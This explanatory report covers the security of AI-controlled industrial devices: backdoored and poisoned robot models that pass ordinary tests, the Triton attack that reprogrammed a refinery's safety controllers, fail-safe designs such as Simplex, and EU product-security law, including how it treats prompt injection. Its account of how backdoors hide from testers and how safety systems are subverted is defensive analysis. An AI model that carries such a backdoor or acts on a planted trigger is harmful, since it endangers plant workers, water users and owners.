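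Simpler checks can catch crude damage. A program could reject any weight, such as 32,768, that is far outside the range training produced, or regularly test the model on a few inputs with known answers. Neither check is likely to detect a carefully planted backdoor.

Developers who record where their training data came from can leave out anonymous sources, or remove a bad source later and train again. These records are practical for 5,000 robot demonstrations but much harder to use for billions of web pages, and a reputable site can still contain an attacker's edit. Developers could also rewrite the data before training on it, as *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes. This might remove an odd trigger phrase, but it could be less effective against a false rule in plain prose, because a faithful rewrite would keep the rule.

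Defenders can, in principle, find backdoors from training by inspecting the data or testing the model before use, as *ROBBIN* (2026), another Rowhammer study, notes. Ordinary tests are not enough, though, because the poisoned models in the experiment by Hu and colleagues scored about the same as clean ones and almost never produced the command without the trigger. A tester has to guess the trigger or search for it. For a robot arm with six joints, trying 20 positions for each joint means checking 64 million starting positions, though a clever search might need far fewer.

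### Which attackers could do it

A lone attacker can rent time on a GPU, and the code for *GPUHammer* is public, but getting onto the same card as a particular victim is harder. A hacktivist who didn't care whose work was lost could crash a shared card and boast about it. For stopping a particular robot or pump, a stolen password would usually work better.

A state has the patience and skill to use Rowhammer on a chosen target. But once it can run programs on the right machine, it can probably send harmful commands directly, as the attackers in Poland did. Memory faults are mainly useful to an attacker who needs to leave no trace in the files or wants to break out of a shared card into the computer behind it.

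Anyone can afford to poison web text, but the attacker can't know whether a developer will collect the documents or which product the model will end up in. This method suits a state that can publish material for years and doesn't need any one attempt to succeed. An insider at a company that supplies training data has a much more reliable route, with or without a state's help.

A lone attacker's most realistic way to compromise connected devices is probably to publish a useful robot model that contains a backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to break into any system and can sign the model with their own valid signature. A small manufacturer that downloads it may have neither the training data to inspect nor the money to train a replacement.

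## Safety systems that limit what a hijacked controller can do

The buyer of a poisoned robot model may never find the backdoor, and the owner of a pump may not notice that an attacker has the password. Engineers can therefore assume that someone will eventually take over the main controller, whether or not it uses AI, and install separate equipment that limits the harm. Chemical plants have done this for decades, with safety systems that shut down the process when conditions become dangerous, whatever the main controller commands.

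This strategy is vulnerable if attackers can take over the safety system itself, as they did in 2017 at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. The controllers there didn't use AI.

### How attackers reprogrammed the safety controllers

A safety controller resembles an ordinary PLC, but engineers design it to fail predictably. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis of the attackers' program, best known as Triton, explains that such a controller often has several processors and can check itself for faults. Petro Rabigh used Triconex safety controllers from Schneider Electric. Rhysider, who interviewed two of the investigators for the podcast Darknet Diaries, says the controllers the attackers reached protected the plant's burners and its sulphur recovery unit. A leak from that unit could release hydrogen sulphide, which can kill almost at once.

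The attackers logged in remotely through a VPN and eventually reached a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. From there, the Triton malware added hidden code to the built-in software in a controller's memory. The code let the attackers read and change the memory and run their own programs, so they could have made the controller ignore a dangerous condition.

A disabled safety system doesn't hurt anyone while the plant runs normally. CISA's analysts thought people could be harmed if attackers disrupted the process and the safety system together, unless the plant had further safeguards. E&E News reports that the attackers had also breached the ordinary control system, so they may have been able to disrupt both.

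The attackers never got that far. On the evening of Friday 4 August 2017, the safety controllers shut down part of the plant. The security company FireEye investigated and found that the processors inside a controller had failed a check on whether their code was valid, according to CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017). The controllers then went into their safe state. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the fault to bugs in Triton. These findings point to a fault in the controllers, not a dangerous condition in the plant, although E&E News describes the shutdown as a last attempt to prevent an explosion.

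The safety system therefore worked, but only because the attackers made a mistake. CISA's analysts fixed the known bugs in a copy of the hidden code and confirmed that it could run an attacker's program on a controller. The attackers seem to have wanted more than a shutdown. FireEye's researchers, quoted in Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*, said the attackers could have halted the plant with a single command but kept trying to install working code.

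There had been an earlier warning in June, when a single safety controller shut down part of the complex for no obvious reason. Schneider Electric's specialists examined the controller in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. The shutdown protected the plant that day, but the attackers kept their access because nobody traced the cause.

The August shutdown lasted more than a week, according to E&E News, or "several days", according to CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*. Rhysider reports that managers restarted the plant while the attackers were still in its network, because keeping it closed was so expensive. Staff then changed passwords and required a second proof of identity. The attackers responded by changing phone numbers in the company's contact lists, which let them capture login codes meant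 to reach employees by text message.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence research institute, over the attack. The charges are allegations. FireEye had named the same institute in 2018, partly because someone had read reports about Triton from an internet address registered to the institute. Some observers found a Russian attack on a Saudi plant odd, since relations between the two countries were improving, and suggested that the attackers were practising. The tool fits a state better than any other kind of attacker, because its developers tailored it to one controller model and software version, and it offered no obvious way to make money.

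### A key in the wrong position

Each Triconex controller has a physical key switch. The controller operates in both the RUN and PROGRAM positions, but it accepts new code only in PROGRAM. Triton can install itself only when the switch is in PROGRAM, according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*. E&E News reports that staff had left at least six controllers in that position, and that the attackers could overwrite only those.

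Turning those keys to RUN would have kept Triton out that night, because a physical key can't be turned over a network. But once Triton's hidden code is in a controller's memory, the attacker can use it whatever position the key is in. A full reset of the controller removes the code.

The staff had an understandable reason to leave the keys in PROGRAM. Rhysider says the walk from the control room to a controller took ten minutes each way, and an engineer who wanted to change a setting had to make the trip twice. He also says an alert about the key positions appeared every day and operators routinely cleared it. ICS-CERT and the FBI both recommend such an alarm, but if Rhysider is right, the plant already had one and it failed because people had stopped paying attention to it.

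Careful use of the key might not stop an attacker, because engineers have to turn it to PROGRAM for maintenance, and an intruder on their computer could wait until they do. Newer Triconex models accept only programs with a valid digital signature, but CISA's analysts point out that the engineers' computer holds what it needs to sign them. ICS-CERT therefore advises connecting that computer only to the safety network. If other systems need data from the safety controllers, the FBI recommends sending it through a one-way link.

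The same rules would apply to a plant run by AI. An AI can read what a safety controller measures, but neither the AI nor anyone who hijacks it should be able to change the safety controller's program.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Instead of shutting down, many machines can keep working under a less capable controller. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex, originally to let engineers try out new control software on a running machine without having to trust the software. A complex controller, which today might be an AI, normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks how close the machine is to a safety boundary. If it gets too close, the monitor switches control to a simple controller that engineers have tested thoroughly or proved correct.

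The main difficulty is deciding how close to danger the system can get before the monitor acts, since the simple controller must still be able to prevent harm. Suppose a tank holds 10,000 litres and must not overflow. The pump adds at most 50 litres a second, and in the worst case nobody is drawing water. The monitor checks the level every 10 seconds. The simple controller stops the inflow by closing a valve, which reduces the flow steadily from 50 litres a second to zero over 20 seconds.

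- Between two checks, the tank can gain 50 × 10 = 500 litres.
- While the valve closes, it can gain 50 × 20 / 2 = 500 litres.

The monitor must therefore hand over control once the tank holds 10,000 − 500 − 500 = 9,000 litres. If the level is just below 9,000 at one check, the AI stays in charge for another 10 seconds and can raise it to almost 9,500. The monitor then switches to the simple controller, and the tank ends up just short of full. The tank won't overflow whatever the AI commands, so engineers need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, which for this tank could be a few lines of code.

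But they also rely on the level sensor, the valve and the figure of 50 litres a second. If an attacker sends the monitor a false reading of 5,000 litres, the tank overflows. A float that rises with the water and cuts the pump's power directly would guard against this, because it has no network connection.

The simple controller must also be out of the attacker's reach. The safety controllers at Petro Rabigh were meant to serve this purpose, but they were on a network that the attackers could enter. Designers can put the two controllers on separate devices, or on one computer with a kernel that keeps programs apart, as the HACMS helicopter did.

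A hijacked AI could still push the water level to the boundary every time it regained control. The tank wouldn't overflow, but the valve would wear out and the owner would lose the benefit of the AI. After an unexplained switch to the simple controller, that controller should stay in charge until a person has found the cause, which didn't happen after the June shutdown in Saudi Arabia.

### Limiting a dose of chlorine

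The size of a part can limit what a hijacked controller does, because an attacker can't change it through the internet. Suppose water flows through a treatment plant at 100 litres a second and needs 2 milligrams (mg) of chlorine per litre, so the dosing pump must deliver 200 mg a second. If the plant's largest pump can deliver only 400 mg a second, the dose cannot exceed 4 mg per litre, whatever the AI commands.

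An attacker who also controls the valves can get around this limit by cutting the flow to 20 litres a second and running the pump at full power. The same 400 mg then goes into a fifth of the water, and the dose rises to 20 mg per litre. The limit must therefore depend on the flow. A separate controller could limit the pump to 4 mg for every litre that passes the flow meter.

| True flow, litres a second | Flow meter reading | Highest dose with the pump's size as the only limit | Highest dose with a limit based on measured flow |
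|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4 mg per litre | 4 mg per litre |
| 20 | 20 | 20 mg per litre | 4 mg per litre |
| 20 | 100 (false) | 20 mg per litre | 20 mg per litre |

In the last row the attacker has also falsified the flow reading, so the separate controller allows 400 mg a second for water that isn't flowing. The meter for the safety limit therefore needs its own connection, which the AI and the main controller can't alter. Some dosing pumps avoid the problem because the moving water drives them. They slow down when the flow falls, and the attacker has no reading to falsify.

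Many plants also use interlocks, which block an action unless a condition is met. An interlock might allow the chlorine pump to run only while a switch in the pipe detects moving water. That prevents chlorine from building up in a stationary pipe, but it wouldn't help at 20 litres a second, because the water is still moving. Plants need both kinds of protection, and someone has to check combinations of commands as well as single ones.

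### What US and allied agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies published guidance that sets out four principles for using AI in industrial plants. Owners should understand the risks of AI and train their staff; use AI only where it suits the job better than established technology; set clear responsibilities and test the AI away from the live process; and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

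The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions mainly because the models can produce plausible but false information, so the advice would apply even to a model that no attacker could manipulate. The agencies expect language models to be used mostly in a company's business systems, perhaps on data exported from the plant, and smaller predictive models to be used closer to the machinery.

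They warn that when an AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They suggest requiring a person to intervene at certain points, for example when the process is about to change state. Operators should learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so investigators can distinguish them from an employee's.

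This advice is good for slow processes, but Petro Rabigh shows its limits. According to E&E News, the engineers on duty saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor when the safety controllers acted. Those controllers act without waiting for a person's approval, as they should in an emergency. Human oversight is better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether to accept a new target from the AI or restart after an unexplained shutdown.

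Besides setting thresholds for when to stop using the AI, plants should have emergency plans that explain how to bypass or replace it. Supplier contracts should let the operator turn off AI features. CISA's 2022 advisory on the Russian attacks also recommends regularly testing manual controls, which the American waterworks used as a fallback.

The 2025 guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for when a plant should stop trusting its AI. Its worked example is an easy case because the AI only gives advice. The AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the stated risk is replacing equipment too early. An owner who wants an AI to set chlorine doses gets sound general principles but has to work out the limits alone.

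### Fixed checks between an AI and a machine

In 2026, researchers proposed putting an ordinary program between the AI and whatever it controls. One example is the distillation gate described earlier, which tests each proposed target in a simulation. Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, built another for a gateway, a device that connects many IoT devices to a network. Several language models propose responses to a cyberattack, but only from a catalogue of ten defences, such as blocking certain senders or dividing the network. A fixed program then makes the final choice, rejecting any combination of defences that conflict with each other or would use too much of the gateway's memory, energy or time.

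The researchers tested the system on 500 and then 1,000 decisions with recorded attack traffic, and it never activated a conflicting combination. Because the fixed program is designed to reject such combinations, this result shows that the program worked but doesn't show whether the models made good choices. The actions are also network defences, which an owner can usually reverse more easily than a wrong movement by a valve or a robot.

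With a short catalogue, a computer can check every combination of actions in advance. Ten defences that are either on or off can form only 1,024 combinations. Thirty could form more than a billion, and such a list can't describe a pump with a continuous range of speeds. Designers would then need limits that depend on measurements, as in the chlorine example.

Jamshidi and colleagues assume that an attacker can distort the information the models receive but can't alter the fixed program, its catalogue or the hardware. The Triton attackers violated that kind of assumption by rewriting the safety controllers. A fixed check defends well against a fooled AI, as CaMeL's rules do for a home assistant, but it needs its own protection against an intruder who attacks it directly.

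For robots, Feng and colleagues argue that software should check each planned action against physical limits, and that hardware should block unsafe commands as a further safeguard. They suggest testing such protection by measures such as how fast an interlock responds and how often a robot recovers after testers deliberately cause a fault. A buyer would learn more from those tests than from a high score for verbally refusing harmful requests.

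### The cost of staying inside the limits

Safety margins make machines less useful. The tank in the example holds 10,000 litres, but the AI can't use the top 1,000 because the monitor takes over at 9,000. Faster equipment reduces this margin. With a check every second and a valve that closes in 4 seconds, it falls to 50 + 100 = 150 litres.

Software can also restrict the AI gradually instead of replacing it. A control barrier function, one of the methods Feng and colleagues mention, limits how fast a process may approach its boundary. For the tank, a simple rule of this kind is

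permitted inflow per second = remaining space / 20

With 1,000 litres of space left, the AI can still use the full 50 litres a second. With 200 left it can use 10, and with 20 left only 1. The AI keeps control and the tank can become almost full, though a real system would need extra margin for delays in the sensor and valve.

Lost output and inconvenience also create pressure to weaken the protection. Petro Rabigh's managers restarted early because each day of closure was expensive, and the key stayed in PROGRAM because turning it back was a nuisance. An owner who bought an AI to run a plant closer to its limits will be tempted to relax those limits. Designers should therefore make the safe option convenient, for instance with a switch that returns to RUN by itself after an hour.

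### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

Unlike a refinery, an aircraft can't shut down in mid-air. Simplex partly solves this problem by switching to a working backup controller instead of turning the system off. For example, a simple autopilot can hold an aircraft level, and an insulin pump can return to the patient's preset background dose.

A hijacked AI is harder to limit safely when people chose an AI because no simple program could do the job. A self-driving car in heavy traffic has to recognise pedestrians, so a backup that can't recognise them can't drive the car safely. The backup could brake, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash.

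Designers can sometimes avoid such situations. A car could travel slowly enough to stop within the range of its sensors, or use only roads with a hard shoulder. A robot that lifts hospital patients could have a mechanical brake that holds the patient in place if the software fails, as long as a nurse is close enough to help. If nothing like this is possible, limiting the damage can't replace keeping attackers out, and the owner has a strong reason not to let an AI do the job alone.

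### Harm within permitted limits

A hijacked controller can do damage without breaking any rule. The chlorine limit prevents an overdose, but an attacker could set the dose to zero and let germs survive in the water, so the system needs a minimum dose as well as a maximum. An attacker could also overheat a large motor by switching it on and off too many times in an hour, even though each start is normal. Designers therefore need to limit the motor's starts per hour as well as its speed.

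Designers can add such rules as they think of them, but they will miss some. This approach works much better for a machine with a few well-understood dangers, like a boiler, than for a kitchen robot, where the same movement may be harmless or dangerous depending on who is nearby.

Limits on individual devices also do not prevent harm from many devices acting together. Suppose an attacker controls 500,000 electric heaters of 2 kilowatts each. Switching on one heater is harmless and within its limits, but switching them all on at once adds a gigawatt of demand, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and could destabilise a power grid. If each heater had a built-in random delay of up to ten minutes that no remote command could override, demand would rise by less than 2 megawatts a second on average, giving grid operators time to respond. However, a manufacturer has little reason to add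 the delay unless someone responsible for the whole grid asks for it.

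## The European law on the security of connected products

Attackers in France and Poland exploited weaknesses that engineers had long known how to avoid. Manufacturers and owners had left them in place, mostly because removing them cost money and brought little visible benefit. The European Union has responded with a law that makes manufacturers responsible for the security of the connected products they sell.

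### Why known defences go unused

A shop owner comparing two refrigeration controllers can see their prices and check that both keep food cold, but cannot see whether one has a hidden login or will still get updates in eight years. The more secure controller costs more to make, and buyers who can't tell the difference will usually choose the cheaper one.

A manufacturer gets paid when it sells a controller but has to pay for updates for years. Stelzer (2025) points out in *Tough times for hackers* that an insecure product may damage its manufacturer's reputation, but that users bear most of the cost. Suppose updates for an old controller cost €200,000 a year and prevent €1 million of damage to shops, while bad publicity would cost the manufacturer only €50,000 (all invented figures). Stopping the updates would save the manufacturer €150,000 a year and cost its customers €1 million.

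The shops could agree to pay for the updates, but only if they knew about the risk. Even then, some of the damage affects other people. A hijacked controller that sends spam still keeps the food cold, so neither the shop nor the manufacturer has much reason to pay to stop the spam.

Buyers sometimes ask for features that make a product less secure. Some Copeland controllers had an administrator account whose password anyone could calculate from the date, much like the hidden login in Danfoss's controllers. A Copeland executive said customers had asked for repeatable passwords, according to Jacobs, in *Copeland refrigeration controllers hit by critical flaws threatening supermarkets and cold storage*. These passwords made maintenance contractors' work easier, but Copeland has since dropped them. Giving buyers better information might not have prevented the problem, which is an argument for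 minimum requirements that apply whatever the customer wants.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. It also covers a manufacturer's own cloud services if the product needs them for one of its functions. A server like the one that gave a hobbyist access to thousands of DJI vacuums would therefore count as part of the product. The Act excludes medical devices, cars, certified aviation products and equipment made only for defence, so it doesn't apply to insulin pumps or military helicopters.

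If a manufacturer runs a robot's AI in its own data centre, the Act covers both the robot and the AI. If the manufacturer rents a model from another company, the Act probably doesn't cover the model, because it covers remote software only if the manufacturer developed it or is responsible for it. The manufacturer would still have to consider the risk of relying on that model.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess the risks of each product and design it accordingly. Where the assessment shows that they are relevant, the requirements include:

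- no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the product goes on sale, and secure default settings;
- controls on who can log in, and as few external interfaces as possible;
- protection of data, commands and settings against unauthorised changes;
- automatic security updates by default, which users can postpone or switch off.

After the sale, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide the updates free of charge. Once a fix is available, the manufacturer must publish the flaw's severity and likely effects. Danfoss's 2025 notice, which described its hidden login as a way to learn usernames and store names, would probably not have met this requirement.

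These duties last for a support period that the manufacturer chooses. The period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the end date before they pay. Five years would be too short for a refrigeration controller that a shop expects to keep for 15. However, the Act lets manufacturers take their competitors' support periods into account, so they may have little reason to offer longer support if everyone in their industry offers short support. The European Commission can set a longer minimum for a type of product if it finds that support periods are inadequate.

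Breaking the main rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A fine of that size would easily outweigh the €150,000 in the example, if the authorities discovered the violation. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but stricter procedures, sometimes involving an outside assessor, apply to listed products such as smart home assistants, smart door locks, routers and firewalls. Refrigeration controllers and PLCs are not on the list, even though a hijacked PLC can do far more damage than a hijacked door lock.

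### An assistant with a weakness nobody can remove

The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness that an attacker can exploit, which seems broad enough to include prompt injection. If it does, a strict reading would ban the sale of any home assistant that reads strangers' messages, because the assistant would have a known vulnerability that, according to Britain's NCSC, no product can fully remove.

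The Commission's guidance of July 2026 is more flexible. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that some risk can remain, but the manufacturer must reduce it enough to meet the requirements, if necessary by changing the product's design or purpose. The manufacturer can't use its own tolerance for risk or the cost of the changes as an excuse. A regulator could therefore accept an assistant that sometimes misreads an invitation but object if the same assistant can open windows without asking. This is only one possible interpretation, since the requirement doesn't yet apply and the guidance isn't legally binding.

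### Would the Act have protected the French refrigerators?

The Act's reporting rules were already in force when attackers heated the French freezers. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves.

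Prompt warnings could have helped owners outside France before the November attacks. *EU cyber law won't force fixes for fridge controllers* (Martin, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would not say whether any manufacturer had notified it of the October attack. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that manufacturers don't have to report a vulnerability if they knew before 11 September that attackers were exploiting it. A new severe incident could still require a report.

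The duty to fix flaws would not have applied to any of the controllers, because their manufacturers had sold them too early.

| When the manufacturer put the controller on the EU market | Must it report attacks? | Must it fix flaws under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 11 December 2027, whether or not it still supports the controller | Yes | No, unless someone later modifies the controller substantially |
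| From 11 December 2027, during the support period | Yes | Yes |
| From 11 December 2027, after support ends | Yes | No |

The law covers old designs that manufacturers keep selling. From December 2027, Danfoss could not legally put new AK-SM800A units on the EU market if they still had the critical flaw that the company left unpatched in November 2026.

Even if the Act had applied for decades, it might not have covered the oldest equipment. Martin reports that customers could order one of the attacked product lines until October 2016. Ten years of support from that date would have ended in the month of the attack.

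The Act also doesn't stop an owner from putting a control page on the internet. Danfoss's manual tells owners not to, so the company could argue that those who do are misusing the product. But manufacturers must design for any use they can reasonably foresee, and with nearly 3,000 Danfoss panels exposed in October, this use would be hard to call unforeseeable. A manufacturer could make its controllers reject connections from the public internet unless the owner changes the setting. Similarly, Danfoss has decided to remove the option to turn off "Strict mode", which adds security protections, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

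### A reason to end support early

Manufacturers can be encouraged to stop supporting a product if support brings legal duties. A year before the attack, Danfoss' *Tech Insider* (2025) announced that the company was ending all service for its discontinued controllers, including the AK-SM800, for which it had still been supplying some minor file updates. Danfoss blamed recent European cybersecurity legislation and said that further service would legally oblige it to maintain security updates.

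This seems too cautious if Danfoss meant the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act's security requirements cover older products only if someone substantially modifies them, and according to the later guidance, security updates usually don't count as substantial modifications. Orrick adds that even a substantial modification of a pre-2027 product doesn't mean the whole product must meet the new standard. However, Danfoss didn't name the Act and may have had another law in mind, such as the EU's rules for radio equipment. It also sells the replacements it recommended, so it had a commercial reason to end support. The minor updates were not security fixes, and stopping them probably made little difference to the attack.

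Another EU law creates the opposite incentive. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to new products from December 2026. Martin explains that a product can count as defective under the directive if its manufacturer fails to provide security updates within its control. But only individuals can claim compensation, and the directive excludes property used solely for business, so a supermarket could not have claimed for its spoiled stock.

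### What the operator must do

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates manufacturers and sellers. A separate EU law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, regulates organisations that operate important services, such as energy, drinking water and healthcare. These organisations must manage their cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and report significant incidents. For example, a manufacturer might have to give a pump controller a secure login, and the waterworks using it would have to plan for break-ins and control who can log in.

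NIS2 leaves out many small organisations. In the food industry, it covers wholesalers and industrial producers but not retailers as such, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, an opinion column in Alliancy. Some of the food factories attacked in October may therefore have had duties under NIS2, while many of the supermarkets and butchers probably had none. The column argues that in such cases security depends largely on contracts between the shop, the installer and the maintenance company.

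Owners can assign responsibilities without waiting for a law. The Legal 500's *Hacked Refrigeration Systems* (2026) advises them to list their connected equipment, find out who can change its settings remotely and how long its software will be supported, and decide who answers an alarm at night. A small butcher's shop could do this in an afternoon with its refrigeration contractor's help.

EU countries can also require important operators covered by NIS2 to use products that meet stricter security rules than those in the Cyber Resilience Act, although they cannot set stricter rules for the sale of products the Act covers. A country could, for example, require its waterworks to use controllers with ten years of guaranteed updates. Manufacturers might then offer the same support to everyone, because maintaining two versions costs more.

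### Poisoned data and the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, they must have measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The general rules for connected products don't mention these ways of attacking an AI model.

High-risk systems include AI that is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI that keeps chlorine within safe limits could therefore qualify, but one that only predicts when a pump will need repair usually would not. Most home assistants would not qualify either, even if they can open a window.

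A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that the manufacturer's declaration shows the level of protection that Article 15 demands. A secure login and regular updates alone should not be enough to show this for a robot whose training data came from strangers. A regulator can ask for records of the data's origin and for thorough testing, but neither the records nor the tests can confirm that the model has not been poisoned.

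These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. They now begin in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as machines and toys, according to Lupa.cz's *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme*. The Commission said companies needed standards and other tools first. A provision on how the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement fits with the Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

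### Objections from volunteers and small manufacturers

When the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, open-source developers feared that it would treat volunteers like manufacturers. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and share, and much of it ends up in commercial products. Volunteers who could be fined millions of euros for a flaw in free code might stop publishing their work.

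Lawmakers changed the text in response. The final Act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to projects they don't control, or to free software that its developers don't use to make money. Foundations and companies that support such projects over the long term have lighter duties, such as adopting a security policy, and regulators cannot fine them. A manufacturer that builds free code into its product must check that code, report any flaw it finds to the project and share its fix. If manufacturers comply, volunteers could get more help than they have now.

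An introductory passage in the Act lists donations above a project's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, which could have discouraged successful projects from accepting donations. According to Orrick, the 2026 guidance says that a donation link alone doesn't show an intention to make a profit, even if donations exceed costs, unless people effectively have to donate to get the software.

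Small manufacturers have received less relief. They can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must meet the same security requirements as large companies. They can reuse a risk assessment for similar products, and they don't have to redesign an existing product if its protections are adequate.

Their strongest complaint is about the official technical standards, many of which are late. Following a standard lets a manufacturer presume that its product complies. Without one, manufacturers of some listed products must pay for an outside assessment. Lupa.cz reports that 17 final drafts were ready in August 2026, and that consultation on some of them would run past the 30 October target for finished standards. The article appeared in the site's promotional section ahead of a conference on the subject, but the dates support its argument. Lupa.cz asks whether the EU will have to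 postpone this law too. So far it has not, and the July guidance changed no obligation or deadline, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

### Britain, the United States and the evidence so far

Britain's rules are narrower but started earlier. Since April 2024, they have banned manufacturers of connected consumer products from using default passwords that are easy to guess or the same on every device. Manufacturers must also explain how to report a security problem and state how long they will provide updates, though the rules set no minimum period. The rules would stop the simplest attacks on a home camera, but they don't cover equipment made only for industry, such as most PLCs.

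The United States chose a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices, the Cyber Trust Mark, which the Federal Communications Commission approved in 2024. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the scheme's administration, withdrew in December 2025. A label can help buyers recognise a secure product, but it does much less to prevent harm to other people, because few buyers will pay extra to stop their camera being used to attack a stranger's website.

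There is little good evidence yet that any of these rules make devices safer. Danfoss obtained an independent certificate for its secure development process and presented it as part of its response to changing regulations and standards. This suggests regulation can influence how a manufacturer works, but one of Danfoss's current controllers still had serious flaws in late 2026.

The Commission must publish its first evaluation of the Cyber Resilience Act by 11 December 2030. Internet scans could provide evidence before then. If the Act works, controllers sold in the EU after December 2027 should have fewer exposed control pages and less outdated software than older units, and the improvement should be larger than in countries without such a law. Researchers would have to account for the effect of recent attacks, since the October attack led many French owners to disconnect their controllers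 although no new law required it.
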